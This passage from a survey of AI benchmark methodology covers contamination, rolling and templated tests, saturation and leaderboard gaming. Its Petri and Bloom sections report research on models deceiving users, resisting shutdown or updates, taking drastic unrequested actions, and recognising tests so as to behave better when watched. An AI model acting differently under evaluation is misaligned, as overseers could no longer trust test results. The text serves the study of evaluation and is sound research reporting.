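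Bowman and Dahl do see a place for occasional adversarial competitions. People would attack each model separately, and organizers would compare how hard it is to find valid errors in each, instead of testing every model on items that fooled one of them. Bartolo and colleagues' experiment allows this kind of comparison, with fooling rates of 59.4% for BiDAF, 47.1% for BERT and 44.0% for RoBERTa. These rates rank the models in the same order as SQuAD does, and no model has an advantage because the questions were written to fool a different one. But a rate depends on the writers as well as the model, so a fair comparison would need equally skilled and motivated people for every model. The organizers would also have to pay for a new attack whenever a developer released a model.

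These experiments used models with at most about 1.5 billion parameters, trained directly on thousands of examples of the task. The training effects may differ in size for current language models, which learn from far more varied data. The bias in the benchmark is likely to persist, because it comes from selecting questions that one model got wrong, whatever that model's size.

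## What benchmarks that add new questions over time have shown

The maintainers of a rolling benchmark choose questions by date, which avoids the bias of collecting questions that one model got wrong. They test models on recent material and retire it once newer models may have trained on it. This protects the test only if a question's date reliably indicates what a model could have learned before the test.

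### Dated questions and release windows

LiveBench, a general test for language models, bases its questions on recent mathematics competitions, scientific preprints, news articles and data sets. It originally covered mathematics, coding, reasoning, data analysis, instruction following and language comprehension. A program can check the answer to every question, so neither people nor language models have to judge the responses. According to *Position* (2026), the maintainers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, which renews the whole test in roughly six months.

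The first updates were less regular. *LiveBench* (2024) reports that the first update added 90 questions, 50 of them in a new spatial reasoning task, for a total of 1,000. The second replaced 132 questions. At that pace, replacing every question would take seven or eight months. The new task also changed the mix of skills tested, so the versions before and after it differed in more than the age of their questions.

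According to Epoch AI's *LiveBench* page, each release has a fixed set of tasks and scoring method, so models can be compared fairly within a release. This does not by itself make scores comparable across releases.

A six-month cycle also leaves many questions that a model could have seen in training. If the maintainers replace a sixth of the questions each month, and a model's training data ended three months before the test, about half the questions would predate the end of that data. The overall score would then mix these with questions the model could not have seen.

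LiveCodeBench collects contest problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and CodeForces and labels each with a date, according to LLM Stats' *LiveCodeBench v6* page. Testers can then limit a model's score to problems published after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. This works if developers report the cutoff correctly and don't add newer material in later training. Models with different cutoffs are scored on different problems, unless testers use only problems newer than every model's cutoff.

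LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder 2025 successor to LiveCodeBench, contains 584 problems from top-level contests, collected as soon as they appeared, before solutions could spread online. Without outside tools, the best model at launch solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones. Newer models have done much better.

### A fixed coding test and a living one

SWE-bench Verified shows what can happen without such updates. It contains 500 real software problems that people had screened for quality. A model gets credit for a problem if its fix passes a set of tests. OpenAI dropped the benchmark because of the 2026 audit described earlier, which examined 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in about 82.

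Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that wrote a valid fix for every problem, without knowing what the tests expected, could therefore score as low as 84%. Some valid fixes would pass anyway, so it could also score higher. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may partly reflect familiarity with the expected fixes. OpenAI found that the leading models it tested could reproduce the original human fix, or details of the problem description, for some tasks.

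New problems would help with the memorized fixes but not with the faulty tests, which the maintainers would have to find and repair in every new batch. That is harder when software builds the batches automatically.

SWE-bench-Live, a version of SWE-bench that its maintainers planned to update monthly, relies on this kind of automation. According to the 2025 paper *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, it launched with 1,319 tasks from 93 software projects, based on problems that users had reported since 2024. The best combination of model and agent software solved 19.25% of these tasks, compared with 43.20% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

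Contamination may explain part of this large gap, but the two sets also differ in other ways. SWE-bench Verified draws on only 12 projects, and people removed its unclear tasks. The living version covers many more projects and did not go through the same human screening, so even a model that had never seen any of the tasks might do worse on it. Testing this would require models older than both sets, a check that Scale AI's team tried for its rebuilt mathematics test.

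### New questions about old facts

A new question can also have an old answer. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this in automated fact-checking, where a system searches the web for evidence and decides whether a claim is true. It compared 901 claims that professional fact-checkers reviewed between October and December 2025 with 491 claims from an older, fixed benchmark, none later than October 2020.

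He and colleagues asked six language models to write a fact-checking article about each claim from memory. A program then compared the evidence in that article with the evidence in the professional fact-checking article. If the evidence matched closely on all three similarity measures, they counted the claim as potentially contaminated for that model.

The newer claims had lower average similarity scores for every model, but between 17.09% and 29.30% of them still counted as potentially contaminated. One claim, published in December 2025, was that an English town had canceled its fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, which happened in Scarborough in 2022. Another claim was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. It was new, but a model could reject it using his birth year and the minimum age for senators.

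Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had the highest figure, 29.30%, but its training cutoff is unknown. He and colleagues suggest that its training data may run into late 2025, in which case some of the claims were not new to it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which has a stated cutoff of August 2025, had the lowest figure, 17.09%. This is the better estimate of how much contamination remains when the claims postdate a model's training cutoff.

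This idea of contamination is broader than training on the test questions, because it includes knowledge that it isn't cheating to have, such as a law from 1986. That knowledge matters here because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a system finds evidence, and a model that already knows the facts can skip much of the search. Two of the models changed the angle of their searches more often on the other claims. Qwen, for example, did so 1.24 times per claim instead of 0.89.

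He and colleagues then compared how well each system judged the two groups of claims, using macro-F1, which gives each type of verdict equal weight.

| Model | Potentially contaminated claims | Other claims | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 61.22% | 49.88% | 11.34 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 57.48% | 47.16% | 10.31 |
| GPT-4o mini | 56.41% | 46.82% | 9.59 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 61.07% | 52.50% | 8.57 |
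| GPT-5.2 | 57.68% | 52.81% | 4.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54.79% | 52.57% | 2.22 |

Gemini 3.0 Flash ranked first on the first group but fourth on the second, where GPT-5.2 ranked first. The differences for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were not statistically significant.

He and colleagues interpret the differences as inflation. Both groups came from the same sources and period and were similar in topic and style, which rules out some other explanations. But claims that can be settled with widely known facts are probably also easier to research, because the web contains more about them. Even a system with no memory of the facts would then show some of the difference, so 11 points is better read as an upper estimate of the inflation.

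### What a drop after the cutoff means

Researchers have often looked for contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. If it does worse on the later ones, they infer that it memorized some of the earlier ones. LiveCodeBench reported such a drop.

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) found in *Test of Time* that the drop in scores after a model's training cutoff depends heavily on how the questions are written. They gathered 20,277 mathematics and physics papers published over 26 months, and had a language model turn theorems from some of them into 1,643 multi-step problems. Eight models with different cutoffs did no worse on problems from papers published after their cutoff, and on average scored 2.2 points higher.

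The team then tested three models on fill-in-the-blank questions made from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers, and this time scores fell after the cutoff. A similar contrast appeared between the original and model-reworded versions of multiple-choice questions about dated events from Wikipedia.

| Source material | Form of question | Models | Change in score after the cutoff, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
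| Mathematics and physics papers | Problems written by a language model | 8 | +2.2 on average |
| 400 of the same papers | Blanks in the original abstract | 3 | −0.7 to −2.3 |
| Wikipedia events | Original wording | 3 | −1.0 to −7.6 |
| Wikipedia events | Reworded by a language model | 3 | −5.0 to +2.8 |

The team also had a model rewrite 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had shown a clear drop on the original problems but did not show one on the rewritten problems.

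One explanation is that the original wording helps a model recall what it has read. To test this, the team used OLMo 2, a language model with published training data, and picked 40 papers from those data. They estimated which training documents had most influenced each answer. The source paper ranked first for 77.5% of fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 17.5% of questions written by a model.

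Rewriting may therefore stop a model from using its memory of a text, which would make it an easy defense against contamination. But it could also hide contamination from people looking for it. The paper warns that a test without a drop isn't necessarily clean, since the questions about the 40 papers were written from documents the model had certainly been trained on.

Some of this evidence is weak. The 400 papers gave about 2,000 blanks, so the standard error of a before-and-after difference is at least two points, about as large as the drops. Three other models had larger drops, from 3.5 to 5.3 points, on a separate set of mathematics papers. The coding result comes from two old models, and one of the three models in the Wikipedia test still had most of its drop after the rewording.

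The rise after the cutoff has no firm explanation either. The paper suggests that the growing number of preprints may include more trivial results, which make easier questions. If so, easier new questions could offset the advantage a model gets from memorizing old ones, and a before-and-after comparison could miss real contamination as well as falsely suggest it.

### Private banks and single-use tests

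Other benchmark makers rely on secrecy. *LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a private bank of more than 220,000 questions in Chinese, expanded from 78,009 university exam questions. For example, a multiple-choice question with four options can become four fill-in-the-blank questions. For each run, software draws 1,000 questions, about 100 from each of ten subjects. The language model GPT-4o grades each answer from 0 to 3.

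This is closer to drawing a fresh sample from the same pool of questions than to a rolling benchmark, although the team also kept adding questions. The models' ranking stayed the same when the team drew new samples of 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000 questions.

Even with fresh samples, the top scores bunched close to 90 out of 100. The paper covers nearly 60 models tested between 2023 and 2025. ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Thinking-Pro scored 93.67, DeepSeek-R1 91.23, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.07 and GPT-5 87.90. The paper attributes this bunching to a limit on how much knowledge models can retain. Errors in the answer key or the grading could also hold scores below 100, and the results don't distinguish between these explanations.

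To check for leaks, the team removed parts of questions and counted how many out of 1,000 each model could complete. DeepSeek-V3 completed 136 questions from C-Eval, a public Chinese benchmark, and 80 from the private bank. But o3-mini completed 45 from C-Eval and 75 from the private bank. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 179 from the private bank and 179 from the English part of AGIEval, another public benchmark. For most models, the private bank looks less leaked than the public tests, but it is not free of leaks. Its questions came from existing exams, so some had probably circulated online before the team collected them.

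According to the paper, the team has now released the whole bank so that others can reproduce the results. Random sampling can't protect the test anymore, because developers could train on all 220,000 questions. Future scores from this bank will mean less unless the team adds enough new private questions.

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?*, avoid this problem by using each test only once. Their system, ArxivRoll, makes a new test every six months from recent scientific preprints. Software turns passages into questions in which the model must put shuffled sentences in order, choose the missing sentences, or pick the correct continuation. After the evaluation, the team publishes the test and marks it as expired.

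The published results come from the 2024b edition. On the sentence-ordering task in computer science, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 57.1%, GPT-4o 42.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 40.5%, each with a standard error of nearly eight points, so most differences between the leading models are too small to rank them.

Some of the low scores look like failures of the scoring method. Qwen3-14B scored 4.7% and Phi-4-reasoning 2.0% on the same task, far below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 31.0%. Liang and colleagues limited answers to 50 tokens (short pieces of text) and accepted only exact matches, so a model that reasons at length first would reach the limit before giving its answer.

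They also propose a "rugged score" to measure how much a model's public results overstate its ability. For a pair of tests in the same field, it is twice the difference between the public and private scores, divided by their sum. A model with 80% on the public test and 30% on the private one would get 2 × 50 / 110, or about 0.91. But the two tests use different tasks, so a high rugged score can come from either contamination or the difference between tasks. A model that is good at answering exam questions and poor at reordering sentences could get the same 0.91 without having seen any test question.

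The name 2024b suggests that the test questions came from preprints posted in the second half of 2024. *Test of Time* lists January 2025 as the training cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the models Liang and colleagues tested. The questions were secret, but the preprints were public and could have been in the model's training data, so a single-use test has to be used soon after its sources are published.

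*Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) measures how well a model predicts newly published text, such as fiction, news, scientific papers and computer code, and uses no questions. A model that assigns high probability to each next piece of text could compress the document into fewer bits. The score is the compressed size as a percentage of the original, so lower is better.

Tan and colleagues tested 80 models on 7,000 samples collected for July 2026. Among the 25 models in their main results, Google's Gemma-4-31B had the best overall score, 6.00% (lower is better). A model with half a billion parameters had the worst, 9.88%. Models that compressed the samples better also tended to be more accurate on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test.

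Developers already optimize something close to this score in pretraining, so they usually improve it by building a better predictor of text in general. That makes the score hard to game, though developers could still favor the kinds of sources it uses. But it doesn't measure whether a model follows instructions or gives safe answers, which depend heavily on later training. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that using recently published text doesn't guarantee a clean test, since new documents can repeat old text.

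### Does refreshing keep a benchmark useful?

Even an uncontaminated benchmark can become saturated, as LLMEval-Fair nearly did. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) classed 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as having high or very high saturation.

Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the noise expected in such a gap. The steps are:

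1. Estimate the variance of each score s as s(1 − s)/m, where m is the effective number of test items. They set m to the square root of the real number, so that a few huge benchmarks don't dominate the results.
2. Add the two variances and take the square root, which gives the standard error of the gap.
3. Divide the gap by this standard error to get R. The index is exp(−R²), which is 1 when the scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows.

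An index of 0.7 or more counts as high, and 0.9 or more as very high. The square root in the first step greatly affects the index. The table shows the index under the three settings that Akhtar and colleagues compared, for a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 items on which the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%.

| Effective number of items | Standard error of the gap | Index | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
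| 1 (size ignored) | 45.9 points | 0.99 | Very high |
| 32 (square root, the default) | 8.2 points | 0.79 | High |
| 1,000 (actual size) | 1.5 points | 0.0005 | Very low |

A four-point gap on 1,000 items is probably real by ordinary statistics, but the default setting treats it as noise. Akhtar and colleagues report that only 23.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same class when they ignored size, and 18.3% when they used the actual size. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of 0.88 and 0.92. Their figure of 29 out of 60 therefore depends on the settings they chose, while the ranking from least to most saturated is more reliable.

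Larger tests were less saturated, partly because of how the index is calculated. In the example, keeping the same two scores but increasing the test to 10,000 items lowers the index from 0.79 to 0.47. Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated, but the trend across age groups was not statistically significant.

Akhtar and colleagues also found no difference between public and private benchmarks, and advise against relying on private test sets alone. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could have detected only a very large effect. It is weak evidence that keeping test sets private doesn't help.

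The study also provides little evidence about refreshing. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates, rotating hidden subsets, and adversarial collection, but they did not compare benchmarks that use these methods with those that don't. They treated each benchmark's properties as fixed, even if its maintainers later changed the questions.

Scores can saturate without overfitting. If a test is valid and every leading model has mastered the task, their scores should bunch together. New questions of equal difficulty would not separate the models again. Maintainers would have to make the test harder, which would slightly change what it measures.

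### Fresh prompts on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website that constantly gets new prompts from its users. Two anonymous models answer each prompt, the user votes for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Developers can't train models on the prompts in advance because users haven't written them yet.

In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could still gain an unfair advantage on Chatbot Arena. The site let developers test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the one they chose. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in the period before Llama 4's release.

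This is selection by luck, as in the earlier example of 100 equally good teams. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average, no matter how fresh the prompts are.

Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with openly available weights together received 29.7%. Developers can learn from this data what users ask and which answers they like. In an experiment, training on Arena data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a separate test built from Arena prompts.

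The operators disputed much of this. They said any developer could submit as many versions as it wanted, and that their policy on testing unreleased models had been public since 2024. They argued that people keep voting after a model's release, so any early advantage from luck fades. They also objected that the training experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model rather than by the site's users.

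Continued voting is a good remedy for luck if the released model gets enough new votes, but it doesn't address tuning a model to voters' tastes, because new votes would reward that tuning too. Many of the study's team worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, so there is reason to check their estimates, though the operators did not deny that private testing took place.

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, reached second place on Chatbot Arena. The public version ranked far lower when the site's operators added it. The operators said that Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they updated their policies. After The Leaderboard Illusion criticized the site's practices, they also said they would change how the site chooses which models to show. These changes address unequal access and undisclosed versions, but voters still determine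 the rankings. A model can therefore rise by giving answers that people like at first sight, even if those answers contain mistakes the voters don't notice.

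## Tests written by templates and language models

Competitions, journals and website users supply new test material only as fast as people write it. Software can produce it on demand, so some benchmark makers generate test items with templates, programs or language models. Some parts of these items vary, and others are the same in every item. The fixed parts matter most for overfitting, because a model trained on the generator's output can learn them without seeing any future test item.

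### Templates for school mathematics

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates. One question describes 62 toys, made up of 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, and asks how many bouncy balls there are. Its template replaces names and numbers with variables, gives each variable a range, and sets conditions that keep the answer a whole number. A program then draws the values and computes the answer. The team produced 50 versions of each question, reviewed ten samples per template by hand, and rechecked any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly.

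Versions of a templated question have different names and numbers but the same story and solution steps. A model that has memorized the answer "14" will fail on a new version, but one that has memorized the method will pass. A high score on a templated test is therefore weak evidence that the original question was not in the training data.

The team also wrote harder versions with one or two extra clauses, and a version with an added clause that should not change the answer. The table shows scores for six of the 25 models. Each score for the generated versions is an average over 50 sets of 100 questions.

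| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |

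For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the center of the scores on the new ones. Changing only the names had little effect, and most of the drop came from changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that some models had seen the original questions in training. They also hypothesize that language models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

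### Memorization or harder arithmetic

The new questions could also be harder. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, noticed that the template for the toy question picks a number of bouncy balls between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original question. Larger numbers have more digits and need more carrying when added. They measured how reliably two models add numbers of different lengths, and used the results to estimate each model's chance of getting all three calculations in the toy question right.

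For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges around the original numbers. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points, and its score did not drop. Arithmetic could therefore explain much of Phi-3.5-mini's drop, but these estimates cover only one of the 100 templates, so they don't establish that it does.

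Mirzadeh and colleagues also took the variation between the 50 sets as a sign of fragile reasoning, but chance alone would produce about as much. If Phi-3.5-mini had an 82% chance of solving each question, its best and worst scores across the 50 sets would typically differ by about 17 points. The observed difference was around 15.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that lets each template have its own difficulty. Only eight models showed a significant change, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20 tests. The numbers in the templated questions were larger overall than those in the originals. Once the team adjusted for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight.

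Długosz and colleagues then tested the eight models with four other prompts, two of which asked for a short Python program instead of a written solution. Five of the models no longer showed a significant drop with any of these prompts. For two of these five, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, they found no explanation for the original drop other than patterns learned from training data. They acknowledge that extreme sensitivity to prompt format could produce the same result.

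Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, though they doubt that extensive significance testing adds much to their main point. The number of models whose scores dropped doesn't settle whether the results are significant, because all 25 faced the same 100 original questions. If the new numbers make the questions harder, most models will do worse, just as the image classifiers did on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

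Still, a non-significant drop doesn't prove that a model's score isn't inflated, because with only 100 original questions, a few points of inflation would be hard to detect in any single model. The safest reading is that a few small models probably relied on familiar questions, but that the templates aren't matched closely enough in difficulty to measure how much this raised their scores. None of the models that Długosz and colleagues tested had more than 30 billion parameters, so their analysis doesn't cover the leading models of 2026.

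The effect of changing a question's numbers may also depend on its language. A study of MGSM-Pro, which applies the same kind of variation to questions in nine languages, found that performance dropped sharply in many languages with little training data when the digits changed. A template that seems harmless in English can therefore make a test much harder in another language.

### The irrelevant clause

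The largest drops in the table come from the added clause. In one example, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five from the total.

*GSM-Symbolic*'s data release did not include its questions with irrelevant clauses, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an informal replication on the forum LessWrong, used new ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote an irrelevant clause for each of 945 usable questions. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and accepted only 117. In one rejected clause, bags of a product "used to contain 8 kgs each" last season, which gives the reader two possible weights.

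On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had drops similar to those in the original study. On the 117 accepted questions, the drops were between zero and two points, none statistically significant. According to the replication, the models had made a reasonable judgment about information that might matter.

That conclusion is probably right for many of the clauses but too generous overall. Small kiwis still count as kiwis, so subtracting the five small ones is a mistake. The check may also be circular. If GPT-5.5 tends to label a clause ambiguous when it might mislead a model, the filter removes the questions that would expose the weakness. A sample of 117 is also too small to rule out a drop of a few points, though it does rule out a drop of 30 points.

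The replication is useful evidence about model-written items, whatever its implications for reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6 was instructed to avoid ambiguity, but GPT-5.5 still rejected 88% of its clauses. Opus rejected 64% when it checked them itself. The two checkers' agreement had a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The measured share of faulty questions therefore depends heavily on which model does the checking.

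### Programs that build whole problems

A procedural generator varies a problem's structure as well as its details. The simplest kind writes addition problems with two random numbers and computes the answers, as in Ivanova and colleagues' addition test. iGSM, cited by Mirzadeh and colleagues, builds mathematics problems from a graph of quantities that depend on one another. Because the program constructs the solution, the answer key should be correct unless the program has a bug.

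A test written from templates can have unlimited new items and still saturate, because its sentence patterns and permitted operations stay fixed. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports an experiment with 8,000 true-or-false logic questions generated by ProntoQA, which chains together rules such as "every carnivore is not herbivorous". All the models scored above 90% at every level of difficulty, so more questions of the same kind would not have separated them.

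Training on generated questions seems to raise scores on new questions of the same kind without helping on slightly different ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions from 50 templates with one extra clause, none of which appeared in the test. The model improved slightly on other questions with one extra clause but got worse on questions with two. This was a single training run on one small model.

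### Questions that one model writes and another checks

Language models can write test questions on subjects where no program can compute the answer. Islam and colleagues built FLAME, a system that writes multiple-choice questions from textbooks. Gemini 3.1 Pro summarizes the concepts in a chapter and how they depend on one another, builds a chain of solution steps, and then writes a question that those steps solve. Claude Opus 4.6 checks each step and sends faulty questions back for repair. FLAME discards questions that keep failing and removes near-duplicates.

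Building the solution first helps because checking a series of steps is easier than solving a problem from scratch. It also ties the question to the chapter. When the researchers asked for questions directly, the results were often only superficially related to the material.

The questions vary, but the textbooks, the answer format and any patterns in how the model writes questions stay the same. The team kept only hard questions because most easy and medium ones were so simple, often asking for definitions, that they hardly distinguished the models being tested.

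Experts checked random samples and found errors in 3% of the machine learning questions and none in the two finance sets. Islam and colleagues compare these rates with 6.5% for MMLU and the 5% cited earlier for GSM8K. The comparison is encouraging but rough, since different people checked each benchmark in different ways. The experts spent 60 hours on finance, enough for about 150 questions at the reported 24 minutes each, and not all of those questions came from the random samples. Even if all 150 were correct, the true error rate could be as high as 2%.

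A more serious problem is that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were also among the models tested. If both make the same error, Gemini can write it into the answer key, Claude can approve it, and both will be marked correct. The experts could find such an error only in the random 10% sample, because the second sample they reviewed contained only questions on which at least one of these two models had been marked wrong.

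FLAME is also hard to compare with other generators. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models Under Data Contamination*, found no standardized criteria for evaluating dynamic benchmarks.

### Petri and Bloom

To test whether a model deceives users or tries to avoid being shut down, researchers need to put it in a situation where it could, not just ask it questions with correct answers. Anthropic generates such situations because fixed tests take a long time to develop and then risk contamination or saturation.

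Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, starts from a seed instruction, a short human-written description of a situation. The first release included 111 seeds. In one, an auditor model poses as a partner in a wealth management firm and gives the target model access to client files, which show that an update the next day will make the target favor high-risk investments. The auditor plays the user, simulates the tools and documents, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, such as deceiving the user.

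*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a companion tool that measures how often one chosen behavior occurs. Given a description of the behavior, a model analyzes it, writes scenarios that might bring it out, and plays the user and the tools in each one. A judge scores every conversation from 1 to 10, and the main result is the share that score 7 or more. The scenarios change with every run, but the description and the choice of models stay fixed, so the team asks researchers to publish those settings with any result.

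To validate Bloom's scores, Gupta and colleagues gave Claude models hidden instructions to behave in ten unusual ways, such as promoting themselves or forming emotional bonds with users. The scores clearly separated nine of the ten altered models from the unaltered versions. The exception was self-promotion, where the transcripts showed that the unaltered model promoted itself about as much. Bloom also ranked four Claude models on bias toward themselves in much the same order as an earlier Anthropic evaluation, partly because the team gave Bloom example transcripts modeled on that evaluation.

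### Situations the generator doesn't produce

The experiment with ten odd behaviors shows that Bloom can measure a behavior that a researcher has already described, but not that generated tests would find one that nobody had thought of. Petri is meant for that kind of exploration, but Anthropic reports that current models are poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch and better at varying an idea that a person supplies.

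The range of situations therefore still depends mainly on the people who write the seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds on topics such as collusion between AI systems. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, includes more than 170. The seeds are public, so a developer could generate thousands of conversations from them and train on the results. Scores on new conversations from the same seeds would then improve, but this would give little assurance about how the model behaves in situations the seeds don't cover.

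The choice of generator also changes what a test finds. Gupta and colleagues had four models play the user in the same scenarios, talking to a model with hidden instructions to become increasingly peppy. When GPT-5 played the user, the altered and unaltered models differed by about one point on the 10-point scale, compared with about six when the other models did. When the team asked models to write political questions, GPT-5's were largely neutral, while Grok 4's leaned toward the Democrats more than any other model's. A low rate of bad behavior may therefore mean that the target is safe or that the generator was bad at provoking such behavior.

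Using several models to generate tests helps. Anthropic's first Petri study used five models as auditors and the same five as judges, which gave 25 auditor-judge pairs for each seed. The auditors had their own weaknesses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, mixed up its own role with the target's in about 10% of conversations.

### Judges that share the generator's errors

The strongest evidence for automated judging comes from 40 transcripts that Gupta and colleagues scored by hand. The rank correlation with the human scores was 0.86 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only 40 transcripts, the 0.86 figure is uncertain by roughly 0.1 in either direction. The transcripts covered 12 behaviors, about three each, which is too few to show that the judge is reliable on any particular behavior. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes.

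Claude models gave almost the same score each time they judged the same transcript, while GPT-5's scores varied more. But consistent scores aren't necessarily accurate, because a judge with a stable bias would also be consistent.

Anthropic found slight evidence of such a bias in the Petri study. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o4-mini as less misaligned than the other judges did, while it mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. GPT-5 could be favoring a style similar to its own, or it could be right and the other judges too harsh. Without human scores for the same transcripts, we can't tell which from this comparison.

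The two Claude judges' scores also correlated more closely than those of any other pair. Averaging the scores of judges from different companies reduces the errors they don't share, but not the errors they all make. If the same models write the scenarios and judge the answers, and they fail to recognize that a certain answer is harmful, they may neither provoke it nor penalize it. To detect this, people would have to score a random sample of all the transcripts, including those that every judge rated harmless.

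### Tests that a model can recognize

A model may behave better when its input looks like a test. Anthropic found that Petri's auditors used "curious" 233 times as often as human chat messages did and "genuine" 183 times as often, and asked 5.8 times as many questions per message. Some simulated messages had dates from before the end of the target model's training data, so they could not have been live. Anthropic thinks Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores in the more extreme scenarios, such as those about self-preservation, slightly understate the problem.

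New scenarios don't remove these signs, because the generator's style produces them in every scenario. Petri 2.0 therefore added a classifier that rejects implausible messages before they reach the target, and Anthropic rewrote many seeds to include more realistic detail. On Claude models, the classifier alone reduced how often the target said in its output that it was being tested by a median of 37.2%, the new seeds alone by 21.7%, and both together by 47.3%.

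About half of the stated recognition therefore remained. A model could also recognize a test without saying so, and Anthropic has no firm evidence on how much the changes reduced this unstated recognition. Rates of misaligned behavior stayed broadly similar for most models, which is some reassurance that stated recognition had not made them look much better aligned than they were.

After the changes, however, several models took drastic actions that nobody had requested less often. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that this was probably because some models missed the opportunities for misconduct, which now came later and were surrounded by ordinary material. A lower score could therefore mean that the test had become worse at presenting those opportunities. Some clues that a model is being tested can't be removed, because a test of whether it abuses unusual power has to give it that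 power.

Anthropic has since released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. An add-on called Dish runs tests with the target's real system prompt and harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and prompts. This should remove many signs that a test is artificial, but Anthropic's announcement includes no figures for how much it affects models' ability to recognize tests.

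### Writing the test at evaluation time

In *Static Benchmarks Are Broken*, Rossiello and Subramaniam (2026) propose generating every benchmark afresh at evaluation time, which rules out training on the test items "by construction". They argue that scores on MMLU and GSM8K fall sharply when someone reorders the answers, rephrases the question or adds a distractor, and that a model that truly had the ability would not be so brittle, since none of these changes the meaning. They blame the use of any fixed test when developers train on the whole web. They think the remaining weaknesses of generated tests can be solved, while those of fixed tests are inherent.

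The central point is sound, since contamination is the strongest argument for new items, and generation provides them cheaply and in large numbers.

Brittleness is not strong enough evidence to show overfitting. On GSM8K, larger numbers explain part of the drop in scores, and many distractors changed the question's meaning for a reasonable reader. A small drop after rewording would not prove that the original score was uncontaminated either, because rewriting can hide contamination, as *Test of Time* warned.

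Generated questions are also not fully independent, because a model that solves one version of a templated question will usually solve the others. A rough estimate, based on the published spread of scores for the six models in the table above, is that the 5,000 questions in *GSM-Symbolic* measure a model's ability on questions of this kind about as precisely as 200 to 400 unrelated questions would. Drawing another 5,000 from the same 100 templates would hardly improve that precision, but writing more templates would.

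Whether the remaining weaknesses can be fixed depends on the kind of test. Makers of mathematics tests can match number ranges, compute answers by program and write more templates. For safety tests, the published fixes have removed only part of the problem, and the attempt to make Petri's scenarios more realistic made some of them less effective. Also, if a generator stays the same for years, developers, or AI agents working for them, can run it as often as they like and tune a model to its patterns without seeing the items in the final test.

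## Whether defenses trained on generated attacks stop new ones

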